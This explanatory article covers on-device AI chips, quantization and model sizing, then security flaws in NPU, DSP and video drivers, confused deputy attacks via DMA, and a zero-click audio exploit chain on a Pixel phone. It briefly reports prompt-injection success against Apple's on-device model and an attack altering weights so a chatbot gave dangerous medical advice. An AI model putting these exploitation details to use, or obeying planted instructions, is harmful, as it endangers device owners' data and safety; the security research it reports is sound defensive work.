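# On-device AI in phones, cars and connected devices: security and reliability

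## What is a neural processing unit, and what changes when a model runs on the device?

On-device AI means running a trained AI model on the phone, car, camera or sensor that collects the data, instead of sending the data to a server. Phones use it to recognize their owner's face and turn speech into text, and since about 2023 some have also run small language models. Cars use it to find lanes and pedestrians, and security cameras use it to tell a person from a cat. The device performs inference, which means it runs a trained model on new input to get an output. Training, in which a developer adjusts the model's numbers using many examples, mostly happens beforehand on far larger machines.

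Many of these devices now contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor designed for the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network. Makers also call it an AI accelerator, Neural Engine or Edge TPU. Android Authority's *It's been 8 years of phone AI chips* traces the phone version back to the Kirin 970 chip in Huawei's Mate 10, and points out that a phone does not strictly need one. Small models run well enough on the general-purpose processor (CPU), and data centres use hardware closer to a graphics processor (GPU). The benefits of an NPU are speed and battery life. A phone's GPU can do the same arithmetic, but much less efficiently in the very small number formats, 4 bits and below, that phone models increasingly use.

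*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on phone AI, lists the benefits to the user: sensitive data can stay on the phone, answers come without a round trip to a server, and features keep working without a network. Its main concern is that running the model on the phone also puts it on hardware its developer does not control.

### How the chip works

A neural network repeats one simple calculation an enormous number of times. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs x by a stored number, the weight w, and adds up the products:

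y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where b is a constant that training also sets. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications and about as many additions, and a network stacks dozens of such layers. The neurons within a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip with enough circuits can compute them side by side.

An NPU contains a grid of multiply-and-add units. On every tick of the chip's clock, each unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. In 2019, Tesla published an unusually full description of the grids in its car chip. The chip has two NPUs, each with 96 × 96 units running at 2 billion ticks per second. The industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so each NPU reaches 2 × 96 × 96 × 2 billion, or about 37 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Makers calculate most TOPS figures this way, which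 assumes that every unit is in use on every tick.

The grid often waits for data, because the weights are in main memory, outside the NPU, and fetching a number from there takes far more time and energy than multiplying it. To reduce the waiting, designers put a small, fast memory beside the grid (32 megabytes in each of Tesla's NPUs) and give the NPU direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write main memory without going through the CPU. The DMA circuit copies a block of weights and a block of input into the small memory, then fetches the next block while the grid multiplies these. It also writes the results back to main memory.

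Current phone chips still follow this plan. Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (2026) describes a new version of the company's Hexagon NPU with 50% more shared on-chip memory than the previous one, to reduce trips to main memory. Besides the grid of matrix hardware, the NPU has vector units for operations on whole lists of numbers and scalar units for control decisions. *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 Hits 5GHz With Neural Fusion Gaming* (Killian, 2026) lists 12 scalar units, 8 vector units and one large tensor unit (the grid) in the phone chip that Qualcomm launched in September 2026. The same chip has separate "micro" NPUs that stay on all the time at low power, for models of up to 200 million weights.

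### Storing a model in few bits

Training usually produces weights of 16 or 32 bits each. Quantization means storing them in few bits, such as 8 or 4, so that the model fits and runs fast on a small chip. The standard formula turns a real number x into an integer q:

q = round(x/s) + z

Here s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring values that the format can express, and z is the zero point, the integer that represents zero. To read the number back, the chip computes s × (q − z). If s = 0.02 and z = 0, the weight x = 0.513 gives 0.513/0.02 = 25.65, which rounds to 26. The chip reads 26 back as 0.52, an error of 0.007. Rounding shifts x/s by at most one half, so the error is at most s/2, which is 0.01 in this case.

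That guarantee holds only inside the range the integers cover. Eight bits allow 256 integers, from −128 to 127, and with s = 0.02 these span −2.56 to 2.54. A weight of 3.1 is outside that range, so it is stored as 127 and reads back as 2.54, an error of 0.56. A developer can raise s to include such outliers, but this rounds every other weight more coarsely. Most of the skill in quantization is in choosing s to balance these two errors.

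Rounding errors grow when fewer bits are used. Spreading the same range over 4 bits, which allow 16 integers, raises s to 0.34 and the worst rounding error to 0.17. With 2 bits and four integers, s is 1.7 and the worst error is 0.85, larger than many of the weights themselves. Rounding a finished model that coarsely would normally ruin it. Developers get around this partly by giving each small group of weights its own scale, and partly by quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training so that the network adjusts to it. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports a language model of about 3 billion weights that the company trained this way for 2 bits. Reducing such a model from 16 bits per weight to 2 shrinks it from 6 gigabytes to about 0.75, which a phone can spare.

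Circuits for small integers also need a fraction of the area and energy of circuits for 32-bit numbers. If both zero points are 0, the sum of the products w × x is roughly the weights' scale times the inputs' scale times the sum of the integer products. The grid can therefore multiply small integers throughout, and the chip applies the two scales once at the end. Chips differ in the details of their arithmetic, so the same model file can give slightly different outputs on two phones.

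### How large a model fits

Makers quote model sizes in parameters, which here means weights. Lilly (2026), in *MediaTek Dimensity 9600 Pro Goes 2nm With 30B-Parameter AI, 185 FPS Gaming*, reports that MediaTek's newest phone chip, which has two NPUs, runs models of up to 30 billion parameters entirely offline. Qualcomm gives the same figure for its own chip. That is ten times the size of Apple's 2025 model, a large increase for one year that needs explaining.

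A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the chip must read all of them from memory each time. A dense model of 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 15 gigabytes. A phone that reads 100 gigabytes per second, a round figure of the right order of magnitude for a flagship, could therefore produce fewer than seven tokens per second, however many TOPS its NPU had. The 30-billion-parameter model that Qualcomm describes is a mixture of experts, a network made up of many sub-networks, and it uses only a few of them, holding about 3 billion parameters, for each token. The chip then reads 1.5 gigabytes per token, which raises the maximum to about 66 tokens per second. Such a model may resemble a large one in knowledge while requiring only as much work per token as a small one, but the phone must still store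 all of its parameters.

Storage is a separate difficulty, since 15 gigabytes is more main memory than most phones have free. Apple addressed this with a 20-billion-parameter model in its third generation of foundation models, which it built with Google in 2026. The full model stays in flash storage, where the phone keeps its photos and apps. Flash is too slow to supply different experts for every token, so the model selects a set of experts when it processes the user's request, loads them into main memory, and changes the selection only occasionally while it generates the response. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at once, depending on the task. Apple reserves this model for its most capable chips and also offers a dense 3-billion-parameter model.

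When a model reads a request, the chip can process all the words together, so each weight it fetches serves many tokens. Reading speed is therefore limited by how fast the chip can multiply, while the speed of writing an answer is limited by memory bandwidth. This is why Qualcomm lists a separate gain for the reading stage, which engineers call "prefill", of up to 50% for 4-bit models. Apple (2026) announced that the A20 Pro chip in the iPhone 18 Pro has a 32-core Neural Engine, twice the AI processing power of the A19 Pro, and 50% more memory bandwidth. By the arithmetic above, an unchanged model might read requests up to twice as fast on the new phone but write answers only about 50% faster.

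TOPS figures are less useful for phones than they once were, and makers quote them less. *Qualcomm Says It Will "Bring AI Everywhere" with Its Latest Snapdragon Chips* reports that the company rated its laptop NPU at 80 TOPS but gave no TOPS figure for the phone chip announced with it. Tokens per second is a more useful measure if the model is known. Qualcomm's *Mobile AI* advertises up to 220 tokens per second. With 100 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, a chip running at that speed can read less than half a gigabyte per token, or about 0.9 billion parameters at 4 bits. A chip can exceed this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, which Qualcomm's newer NPU supports, but 220 tokens per second is clearly not the speed of the largest model the phone can hold.

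Hardware varies far more outside phones. In 2025, Nvidia began shipping developers Drive AGX Thor, a computer for cars that it rates at 1,000 TOPS for 8-bit numbers. The developer kit has 64 gigabytes of memory, enough for tens of billions of parameters. But a car has to respond quickly. The memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, so reading 10 gigabytes of weights once takes about 37 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

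Sony's IMX500 is a camera chip with a processor built into the image sensor. Its 8 megabytes of memory must hold both the model and its working data, so a model that uses 8 bits per parameter must have well under 8 million parameters. That is enough to detect people or sort pictures into a thousand categories, and the camera can then send the word "person" instead of the picture. The STM32N6 from STMicroelectronics is a microcontroller, the kind of cheap single-chip computer found in appliances and industrial sensors. Its NPU performs 0.6 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of Thor's figure, and the chip has 4.2 megabytes of memory. Designers can add external memory for larger models, but using it is slower and takes more power.

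### One photo, three routes

Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that checks a photo of the skin for signs of cancer. The app is a good example for tracing what happens on the device because the photo is private and the answer matters.

The user takes the picture, and the app prepares it for the model. It might shrink the photo to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and scale those numbers to the range the model expects. The app also comes with a model file, which contains the model's weights and structure as shipped to the device. According to Huang and colleagues, this file also specifies the shape of the input, the operations and their order, and the meaning of the output.

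The runtime is the software that loads a model file and assigns its operations to the CPU, GPU or NPU, based on which operations each processor supports and how much memory is free. An operation that the NPU doesn't support runs on the CPU. If that operation falls in the middle of the network, the data has to move to the CPU and back, which can cancel out the time the NPU saved. Google's earlier Android interface, NNAPI, gave apps one way to address every maker's chip, but according to Android Authority, it left speed and reliability to each maker's drivers. Google has since retired NNAPI, and Samsung withdrew its own toolkit. Android apps can now use LiteRT, a runtime that Google introduced in 2024 and that supports Qualcomm and MediaTek NPUs. Android Authority still expects CPUs and GPUs to do much of the work in independent developers' apps, so a model that runs on the device may not use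 the NPU at all.

If the runtime chooses the NPU, it needs a driver, the part of the operating system that passes an app's requests to a piece of hardware. The driver typically runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with far more power than any app has. It checks the request, sets aside memory for the photo and the result, and puts the job in a queue. With DMA, the NPU reads memory without going through the CPU, so it also bypasses the protections the CPU uses to keep one app out of another's data. A separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU, limits which parts of memory a device such as an NPU can reach. But the operating system sets those limits, and if the driver tracks memory incorrectly, they will be wrong.

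The last piece of software is the firmware, which runs on the chip. It takes the job from the queue, starts the DMA transfers and the grid, and signals the driver when the result is in memory. The result is a short list of scores, which the app turns into a message, for instance that the mark looks like melanoma and the user should see a dermatologist. Some phones can run all or part of this inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. Otherwise the weights and the photo are in ordinary memory during the computation.

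If the model runs on a server instead, the app still takes and prepares the photo, but then encrypts it and sends it to the developer's machines, which decrypt it, run the model and return the scores. The phone needs a network connection, but no NPU or model file. The model can be far larger, and the developer can correct it in one place for everybody, watch for suspicious use, and block a customer who sends a million photos. But the developer also receives a picture of the user's skin, and the user has to trust the developer to handle it properly.

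A hybrid system runs models both on the device and on servers. In the skin app, a small model on the phone could reject blurred photos, settle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a large model on a server. Apple's hybrid system is the most elaborate in wide use. Its on-device models handle tasks such as dictation and spoken voices, while image generation and complex reasoning go to models on Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI requests. Apple promises that this system will never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. Apple's most capable model runs there on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Each server request costs money, so Apple sets daily limits on the features that depend on servers and plans to charge for more use. The iPhone 18 Pro has the most powerful NPU Apple has put in a phone, but its new optional mode for proving that a picture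 is genuine still relies on servers. The phone's sensor signs the raw data, which then goes to Private Cloud Compute to be developed into an image.

### What moves, and who can reach it

When a model runs on the device instead of a server, data may stay on the device, but the developer has to distribute the model. Huang and colleagues argue that this creates a security problem for the developer as soon as the model ships, because someone may copy the weights or alter them so that the device runs a model the developer never made. Encrypting the model file gives only partial protection, because the weights have to be readable somewhere when the chip multiplies them. The model therefore has to be protected in storage, in main memory and on its way to the NPU.

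Qualcomm says that "what happens on your device can stay on your device", and "can" is accurate. With local inference, a skin app doesn't need to send the user's photo away for analysis, but it can still upload the photo or the diagnosis, and the diagnosis could be more sensitive.

How much of this an attacker can exploit depends largely on where the attacker stands.

An attacker who sends content remotely has no software on the device and can only supply something that the device will process, such as a message, an image or a web page, or, for a car, a sticker on a road sign. The device's own features then feed it to a model.

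A malicious app is already on the phone, usually because the user installed it for some other purpose. The operating system keeps it out of other apps' files and memory, but it may still be able to submit work to the runtime and the NPU driver like any other app. It also shares the NPU with every other app that uses the chip. It could therefore look for bugs in the driver, or learn something from how long the chip's work takes.

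A person holding the device, whether a thief, a repairer or the owner, has time and physical access. Someone who wants the skin app's model can buy a phone, install the app and study its files without breaking into the developer's network. Owners can also attach instruments to the hardware or replace its software. The interests of user and developer differ here, since a measure that shields the model from the owner does not protect the owner's photos.

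Huang and colleagues instead classify attackers by whether they control the input, the model file or the running computation. The two schemes only partly overlap, because one attack can involve several positions. In an example from the survey, an attacker extracts the model from an app that recognizes traffic signs, which requires only a copy of the app. The attacker then adds a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and rebuilds the app. A specially prepared roadside sign can then trigger the backdoor, but only if someone's device runs the altered app, which is a considerable condition. According to the survey, many published attacks on phone AI depend on similarly strong assumptions, while existing defences are partial and reduce speed or convenience.

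## Can a malicious app use the AI chip to take over the device?

On some devices, a malicious app can use the AI chip (NPU) to take over the device. An app that can submit work to the NPU may give it a job that refers to memory the app isn't allowed to read. It may also exploit a bug in the driver to gain kernel privileges, which give it control of the whole device. A Google researcher has used an app with no permissions to take full control of recent phones with Qualcomm chips, and attackers have exploited flaws in Samsung's NPU driver and in the Qualcomm driver that handles AI work.

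Operating systems keep apps apart by controlling which memory addresses each app can use. The kernel divides memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and gives each app a page table, which the CPU uses to translate the app's addresses into physical locations every time the app accesses memory. If the skin app stores a photo in one page, a game's table has no entry for that page, so the game can't reach the photo.

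Direct memory access (DMA) bypasses the CPU's page tables. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) describes accelerators and other devices with DMA as independent bus masters, meaning that each sends its own requests to main memory. Something else therefore has to determine which pages the NPU may read, and for which app, but many chips have nothing that does this completely.

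### An NPU job, step by step

Danduri's slide presentation *Speed Kills* traces a job through a chip from NXP, a Dutch maker of processors for cars and industry. The presentation preceded a larger study of the same name. Its example model sorts pictures into categories and takes an input the same size as the skin app's photo.

When the device starts, the driver finds the NPU, builds a page table for it in main memory, and writes the table's location into the NPU's registers so that the NPU can translate addresses itself. All apps share this one table.

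To run a model on the AI chip (NPU), an app first has to open the chip's driver, and the operating system can block it. Phone makers differ on whether they allow ordinary apps this access. The security policy quoted in *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor* (Jhong, Ramdhan and Pan, 2025) lets ordinary apps open the NPU driver directly on Samsung phones with the company's own Exynos chips.

The app then needs memory that it shares with the NPU. The driver gives it access to a reserved region for commands, and adds the pages that hold the photo and the result to the NPU's table. At this step the driver has to check that the pages belong to the app, that the buffer is as long as the app claims, and that it begins where the driver assumes. Qualcomm's driver once failed to handle a buffer whose start did not fall on the expected boundary, a flaw recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-47388* (2026). (CVE numbers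 identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.)

The runtime, which is part of the app's own process, writes the commands into the shared region. The commands specify which operations the NPU should perform and where in memory to find the data. Since the app can write anything there, the driver or the NPU should check every address against the pages that app may use. In the design Danduri describes, the software that builds the commands is closed source, the driver passes them on without checking the addresses, and the NPU doesn't check them either.

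Even a driver that checks an app's commands can check them too early, because the app can still write to shared memory after the driver has approved its contents. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms*, found this fault in Samsung's NPU. The kernel checked a number in shared memory and the firmware later read it again, so the app could change it in between. Samsung had added range checks on both sides after an earlier flaw, but these did not help because the firmware could use a different value from the one the kernel had checked. Copying the commands to memory that the app cannot reach, and checking the copy, would prevent this but take some extra time.

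A call to the driver then submits the job. The NPU reads the commands, translates the addresses, fetches the weights and the photo, and writes the scores to the result buffer. It handles commands from several apps but has no record of which app each command came from, so it cannot refuse a bad address at this last step.

When the job ends, the driver should remove the photo's pages from the NPU's table and delete its own records of them. If it does this too soon, the NPU or another part of the driver keeps using memory that may already have been reassigned. Programmers call this a use-after-free, and many of the driver flaws described below are of this type.

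An app that exploits the missing check on addresses carries out a confused deputy attack, in which a program tricks a more privileged component into using its privileges on the program's behalf. A game has no access to the skin photo, but the NPU does, because the skin app's job put the photo's pages in the shared table. If the game submits a job that gives the photo's address as its input, the NPU reads the photo and writes something calculated from it into a buffer that the game can read. If the job gives the address of another app's page as its output, the NPU overwrites that page. If the table also covers the kernel's memory, the game may be able to change the kernel and take over the device.

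Danduri traces these weaknesses to shortcuts that vendors took for speed. The app, the kernel and the NPU share memory to avoid copying data. The app communicates with the NPU through that memory as much as possible, because going through the kernel takes time. Some drivers map whole regions of memory in advance instead of mapping pages one at a time. In Danduri's demonstration, the attack required corrupting only four bytes in the memory of the app that submitted the job. An attacker could therefore use a legitimate app with a bug about as effectively as a malicious one.

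### What an IOMMU stops

The NXP chip's NPU translates addresses itself. On many other chips, an IOMMU outside the NPU does this using its own table of permitted pages, and blocks access to any address without an entry. If the table lists only a few buffers, an attacker who has taken over the NPU's firmware still cannot read the kernel's memory or another app's messages. The IOMMU also helps reliability because it blocks wrong addresses produced by ordinary bugs, making them harmless.

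An IOMMU distinguishes between devices but not between the apps using them. If the driver puts every app's buffers in one table, every job can reach all of them. Danduri makes the same point about the NXP design, where protecting the kernel's memory would still leave apps exposed to one another. Some IOMMUs can hold several tables for one device and switch between them, but then the driver and the NPU must label each job correctly.

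An IOMMU also works in whole pages, which Cheng (2025) criticizes as too coarse. The skin photo takes up 150,528 bytes if each colour value is one byte. Starting at a page boundary, it fills 36 pages and three quarters of a 37th. The IOMMU has to open all of that last page, including 1,024 bytes that may hold something else. The model's output leaves more of a page exposed, because the 1,001 scores from Danduri's example model, at one byte each, leave 3,095 bytes over. A carefully written driver keeps the rest of the page empty. Cheng's alternative would extend to accelerators the approach of CHERI, a processor design in which every pointer carries the exact limits of the memory it may reach.

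Delays in clearing old address translations create another gap. An IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache for speed, but clearing an entry takes time, so some operating systems let old entries accumulate and clear them in batches. Until then, the device can still reach pages that the kernel may already have given to another program. Chip designers have also begun to let many accelerators share one large translation cache, and *ShareMMU* warns that this adds further security risks when the programs using the accelerators do not trust one another.

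All of this assumes that the IOMMU is set up properly. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes how the security company Eclypsium attacked an improperly configured Nvidia data-centre server. The company used a companion chip with access to the server's memory to alter a model's weights in under a minute. The altered model then produced advice that a user with chest pain should stay at home. Nvidia replied that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect depends on how they are configured. The attack works only if certain security settings are off, and a phone's owner has no way to inspect the equivalent settings.

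The IOMMU also leaves the driver itself unrestrained. An attacker who controls the driver can rewrite the IOMMU's table or simply ignore it.

### How common confused deputy attacks could be

In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) examined accelerators from seven vendors to find out how far the problem extends beyond NXP. The vendors were Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, Amazon Web Services and Rockchip. Each has its own driver, runtime and command format, which would make a manual study slow, so the researchers built DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a large language model to help extract the information relevant to a confused deputy attack. DeputyHunt combines static analysis, which examines code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes the software as it runs. The researchers used the extracted information to determine whether an attack was feasible on each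 accelerator.

It was feasible on six of the seven. Danduri and Machiry estimate that it affects more than 128 systems-on-chip (chip designs that combine a CPU, an accelerator and other parts) and more than 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are tracked as CVE-2025-66425.

Six out of seven is a high proportion for vendors that mostly write their own software, and it suggests a shared design habit more than separate mistakes. The figure of 100 million needs more caution, because the attack starts from code already running on the device, and these accelerators are often in cameras, robots and industrial machines on which nobody installs apps. On those devices, an attacker would first have to break into a program that the manufacturer installed. The list also leaves out Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung and MediaTek, whose chips are in most phones. So the study is better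 evidence about embedded computers than about phones.

In earlier slides, Danduri suggested that the kernel driver check every address in the commands before passing them on. Vendors might then have to reveal how their closed software builds those commands. The alternative was for the accelerator to pause before accessing a region of memory while the CPU checks whether the current command may use it. The 2026 study proposes a defence that also checks memory accesses on demand. Danduri and Machiry tested it in gem5-SALAM, a program that simulates computers with accelerators, and found that jobs took about 15% longer.

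They call that overhead minimal. It would be for an app that sorts holiday photos, but a job that now takes 30 milliseconds would take 34.5, too long for a camera that delivers a frame every 33. The overhead on real chips could also be higher or lower than in the simulator. Vendors introduced the shortcuts to save time, so many of them will probably be reluctant to accept even a 15% slowdown. A new chip could avoid much of the overhead by keeping a separate page table for each app and switching tables between jobs, but this wouldn't help devices already sold.

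### Flaws in the drivers

An attacker who finds a bug in the driver doesn't need a confused deputy attack on the NPU. Because the kernel controls what every app may do, an attacker who can change its memory can usually gain root, the account with full control of the system. On phones, the evidence for driver attacks is much more direct than for confused deputy attacks.

Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU developed out of its digital signal processor (DSP), a chip for processing sound and images, and AI work still reaches it through the DSP driver. In 2024 Amnesty International passed crash logs from an exploit used in real attacks to Google's Threat Analysis Group. Jenkins, of Google's Project Zero security team, had to investigate without a copy of the exploit. Four of the six logs were informative, and they pointed to the DSP driver. In two of them, a field that should contain a number from 0 to about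 6 contained one around 1.7 billion. Something had overwritten the driver's records with a date, which computers often store as the number of seconds since 1970. One of the values corresponded to the afternoon of 17 December 2023, close to the time of the attack.

The logs were not enough to identify the bug, so Jenkins and a colleague, Jann Horn, read through the driver's code. The investigation uncovered six vulnerabilities in two and a half months, including one that the Threat Analysis Group reported was used in real attacks.

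The bugs are mostly bookkeeping errors. In one, a counter goes up with each request of a certain kind and never comes down. After about 4.3 billion requests it overflows, and the kernel can free memory that is still in use. Jenkins estimates that this takes at least 14 hours, which means sending about 85,000 requests per second. In another, the driver sets a flag when a 32-bit program uses a connection and never clears it. While the flag is set, the driver treats addresses from the app as if they came from the kernel, which lets the app read the kernel's memory.

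Three more of the flaws are use-after-frees in the driver's records of DMA buffers. Each record has two counts of how many parts of the software are using it. Many code paths create or delete records, and some delete a record after checking only one of the counts, or keep using it after another request can delete it. The DMA buffers avoid copying data between the CPU and the DSP, so in Qualcomm's driver, too, the complexity comes from the pursuit of speed.

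An ordinary app cannot open this driver directly. But Jenkins explains that on at least some phones, the app can get limited access through a system service, which opens the driver and passes it the connection.

Qualcomm's second-generation driver dates from May 2025. In *From Zero To Root*, a talk at the OffensiveCon conference in 2026, Gong, a member of Google's Android Red Team, counted seven flaws in the first generation and four in the second. One of the four, CVE-2025-47394, was enough for an app with no permissions to gain root on the latest Qualcomm devices. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-47394* (2026), the driver miscalculates an offset when it copies overlapping buffers. Gong describes the exploit as highly reliable and says that it overcame the kernel's modern defences, including the random placement of the kernel in memory. The lower count is weak evidence that the new driver is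 safer, since researchers had only about a year to examine it. Qualcomm has also listed a flaw in its DSP service that was reported in November 2025 and rated high.

Samsung's record is at least as bad. Jhong and colleagues, who work for the security company STAR Labs, spent a month on Exynos chips in 2024 and found 13 flaws, ten of them in NPU software. In one case, the driver keeps a list of 20 items but accepts position numbers up to 255, so a request can write past the end of the list. In another, a loop processes only two of the three addresses supplied by the app, and the kernel then frees whatever memory is at the third, unchecked address. The second flaw exists only on the Exynos 1380, while others affect different combinations of cheap and expensive chips. Jhong and colleagues blame Samsung's practice of maintaining separate versions of the code.

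STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-23099* (2025) confirms that a third-party app with no special privileges can reach one of the ten flaws. The driver reserves memory for a small queue, accepts a second request for a larger one without reserving more, and then uses the larger size. Jhong and colleagues used the flaw to read and write the kernel's memory. They also found through random testing that certain start-up requests made the NPU's firmware hang and crashed the whole phone. Samsung's chip division fixed all 13 in June 2025, six months after the report.

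Attackers had exploited an earlier flaw in the Samsung NPU driver, CVE-2022-22265, which Zhang and colleagues list. The driver could free the same piece of memory twice (a double free), which corrupts the kernel's record of which memory is in use. One of the bugs that Jhong and colleagues found more than two years later was another double free in the same function.

The software for other makers' AI chips has had flaws too. Zhang and colleagues also describe five in the software for Apple's Neural Engine, including missing limits on positions in a list and a value that can change between the two times the software reads it. In February, Intel (2026) published an advisory on flaws in its NPU drivers for PCs that may let a program gain privileges or stop the system from working. Intel rated them medium severity.

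### Firmware, and devices with less protection

The firmware on an NPU usually has fewer defences than the kernel. Zhang and colleagues examined Samsung's NPU firmware in detail. It runs on a small 32-bit processor inside the NPU and controls the grid. At the time of their research, the phone loaded this firmware without checking a signature, so it would have accepted an altered version. The firmware always placed its code and data at the same addresses, and the processor would run instructions from memory meant for data. Phone operating systems gave up both practices years ago because they make memory errors much easier to exploit. Zhang and colleagues ran their own code on the NPU. What an attacker can do next depends on the IOMMU. If it tightly restricts which memory the NPU can access, the attacker may reach only the photos and models that pass through the NPU.

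In June 2026, Google fixed two flaws in the Edge TPU, the NPU in its Pixel phones. Neither flaw alone gives an ordinary app a way in. CVE-2026-0137 is a use-after-free in the driver. According to Google's description in OSV's *PUB-A-467353904* (2026), an attacker needs System privileges to exploit it, and those belong to parts of Android itself. CVE-2026-0150 is in the firmware, which writes outside its buffer after a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it.

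Database entries differ on how much access an attacker needs to exploit the firmware flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0150* (2026) shows a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which assumes low privileges, such as those of an ordinary app. But the description in the same entry, which Google wrote, lists root as the requirement, as does Google's own entry in OSV's *PUB-A-494623587* (2026). Google's description is the better guide, because Google issued the CVE number and knows the code. Google still rates the flaw as high severity. An attacker with root already controls the operating system, but control of the firmware could offer a place to hide, or access to memory that the operating system cannot read.

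Microcontrollers generally have weaker memory protection than phones. Most have no memory management unit, the part of a CPU that applies page tables, so they cannot give each program its own address space. Many have a simpler memory protection unit, which can mark a few regions of memory as read-only or off limits. Developers often leave this unit unused because dividing a program into protected parts takes work and slows the program down. The unit also checks only the CPU's memory accesses, so DMA can bypass it. Some newer chips add filters that restrict each hardware component's access to memory, but developers have to configure those too.

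Without such protection, an attacker would not need a confused deputy attack on a microcontroller, because the code that reads network messages, the model, the camera image and the NPU's commands all share one memory. A bug in the network code can expose the rest, so a single bug in the device maker's own code is more serious than it would be on a phone. Samsung's NPU firmware, with its fixed addresses and executable data, resembles the software on many of these devices. But a thermostat or smoke sensor has no app store, and its maker supplies all the software, so an attacker has to enter through the network, the sensor or physical access. Malicious apps are therefore mainly a problem for phones, and for cars and televisions that accept apps.

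### Are GPUs and video chips any safer?

Other chips that share a phone's memory have the same faults as NPUs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0478* (2025) describes a GPU flaw that lets a program with no privileges read and write arbitrary pages of physical memory, including the kernel's. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-0106* (2026), the driver for the video unit in Google's Pixel phones did not check the range of addresses it mapped into an app, and an attacker needed no extra privileges to exploit this. Researchers have also used a video driver as the last step in a zero-click attack on Pixel phones, which requires no action by the victim. Gong notes that GPU drivers were among the most common ways to gain root access before researchers turned to Qualcomm's DSP.

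These flaws have little to do with AI itself. They come from fast chips, shared memory and complicated kernel drivers, and a phone without an NPU would still face similar risks from its GPU. The NPU still adds risk, because each driver that apps can reach is another place for a mistake, and an attacker needs only one. NPU drivers are also newer, and makers change them often to keep up with new models. Jhong and colleagues chose Exynos partly because few people had published bugs in it. GPU drivers have had many more years of attacks and repairs, and modern GPUs commonly give each program a separate page table, a protection that the NXP design lacks.

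An operating system can restrict access to an NPU more easily than access to a GPU, which almost every app needs to draw its screen. Far fewer apps need an NPU, and most of those could send their model and input to a system service that checks the request and runs the job for them. The extra step would take some time, and the service would have to avoid sharing its connection to the driver with apps. Qualcomm's service did share that connection.

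## Can a message or a web page attack the AI on a device?

Yes, an attacker with no app on a phone can send it harmful content, and AI features have increased how much phones process without the user asking. The content can exploit a bug in the ordinary software, such as an audio decoder, that prepares input for an AI feature, or it can contain text that a language model treats as instructions. Researchers have taken over a Pixel 9 through an audio message that its owner never opened, and they have made Apple's on-device language model follow planted instructions in 76 of 100 trials.

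### An audio message nobody opened

Google Messages transcribes incoming audio. The phone must first decode the compressed file so that a model can transcribe it, and it does both before the user opens the message. Project Zero points out that this exposed the audio decoders of most Android phones to zero-click attacks. On the Pixel 9, another Google process also decodes incoming audio, apparently to make messages searchable.

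Both processes use every decoder on the phone, including Dolby's, which is mainly for films and television. Android phones have no software for recording in Dolby's formats, so a genuine message would almost never contain a file in one of them.

The flaw in the Dolby decoder, CVE-2025-54957, is an arithmetic error. A Dolby file can carry extra data alongside the sound, and it records the length of each piece. The decoder rounds that length up to a multiple of eight and reserves that much memory. If the recorded length is close to the largest number the processor can hold, the rounded number rolls over to almost zero, like an odometer. The decoder then reserves far too little memory and copies data past the end of it, overwriting whatever is stored there. Project Zero used this to run its own code inside the decoder.

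Android runs its decoders in a sandbox that keeps them away from the user's messages and photos, so the team needed another flaw to get out. Jenkins found one in the driver for BigWave, the part of the Pixel's chip that speeds up video decoding. The sandbox lets decoders open this driver because some of them need the hardware. The flaw, CVE-2025-36934, is a use-after-free like those in Qualcomm's driver. When a job takes more than 16 seconds, the driver stops waiting for it, and an app can then make the driver free the job's records too soon. The flaw gave the team control of the kernel. In Project Zero's demonstration, the phone took a picture and sent it to an outside address.

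Neither flaw was in a model or an NPU. The AI feature made them easier to exploit, because without automatic transcription the attacker would have had to persuade the owner to play the file. A better transcription model would not have prevented the attack, which was complete before any model received the sound.

### How much work the attack took

Project Zero published estimates of its effort:

| | Dolby decoder | BigWave driver |
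|---|---|---|
| Preparation | about 3 weeks | about 4 weeks, to build an analysis tool |
| Finding the flaw | less than 2 days | less than 1 day |
| Writing the exploit | 8 person-weeks | 3 person-weeks |
| Extra work if a missing protection had been in place | at least 1 person-month | about 6 weeks |

The last row concerns two protections that Android documents but the Pixel 9 lacked in practice. One is a filter on the requests that a decoder may make to the kernel. Android's public code includes it and Samsung's S24 enforces it, but Google had left it out of the Pixel 9. The other is the random placement of the kernel in memory, which does not work on Pixels because of a problem known since 2016. With both in place, the exploits would have taken about 21 person-weeks instead of 11, and the team might not have bothered with the driver. A company that sells phone exploits could still spend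 21 person-weeks on them. The team also had Gemini write some of the routine code, and newer models could probably do more of the work.

The decoder exploit works only about once in 255 attempts, because the attacker has to guess where Android has placed certain data. But after a wrong guess crashes the decoder, it restarts in about three seconds, and the attacker can send another message. At that pace, 255 attempts would take about 13 minutes, although the owner might notice a few hundred strange audio messages.

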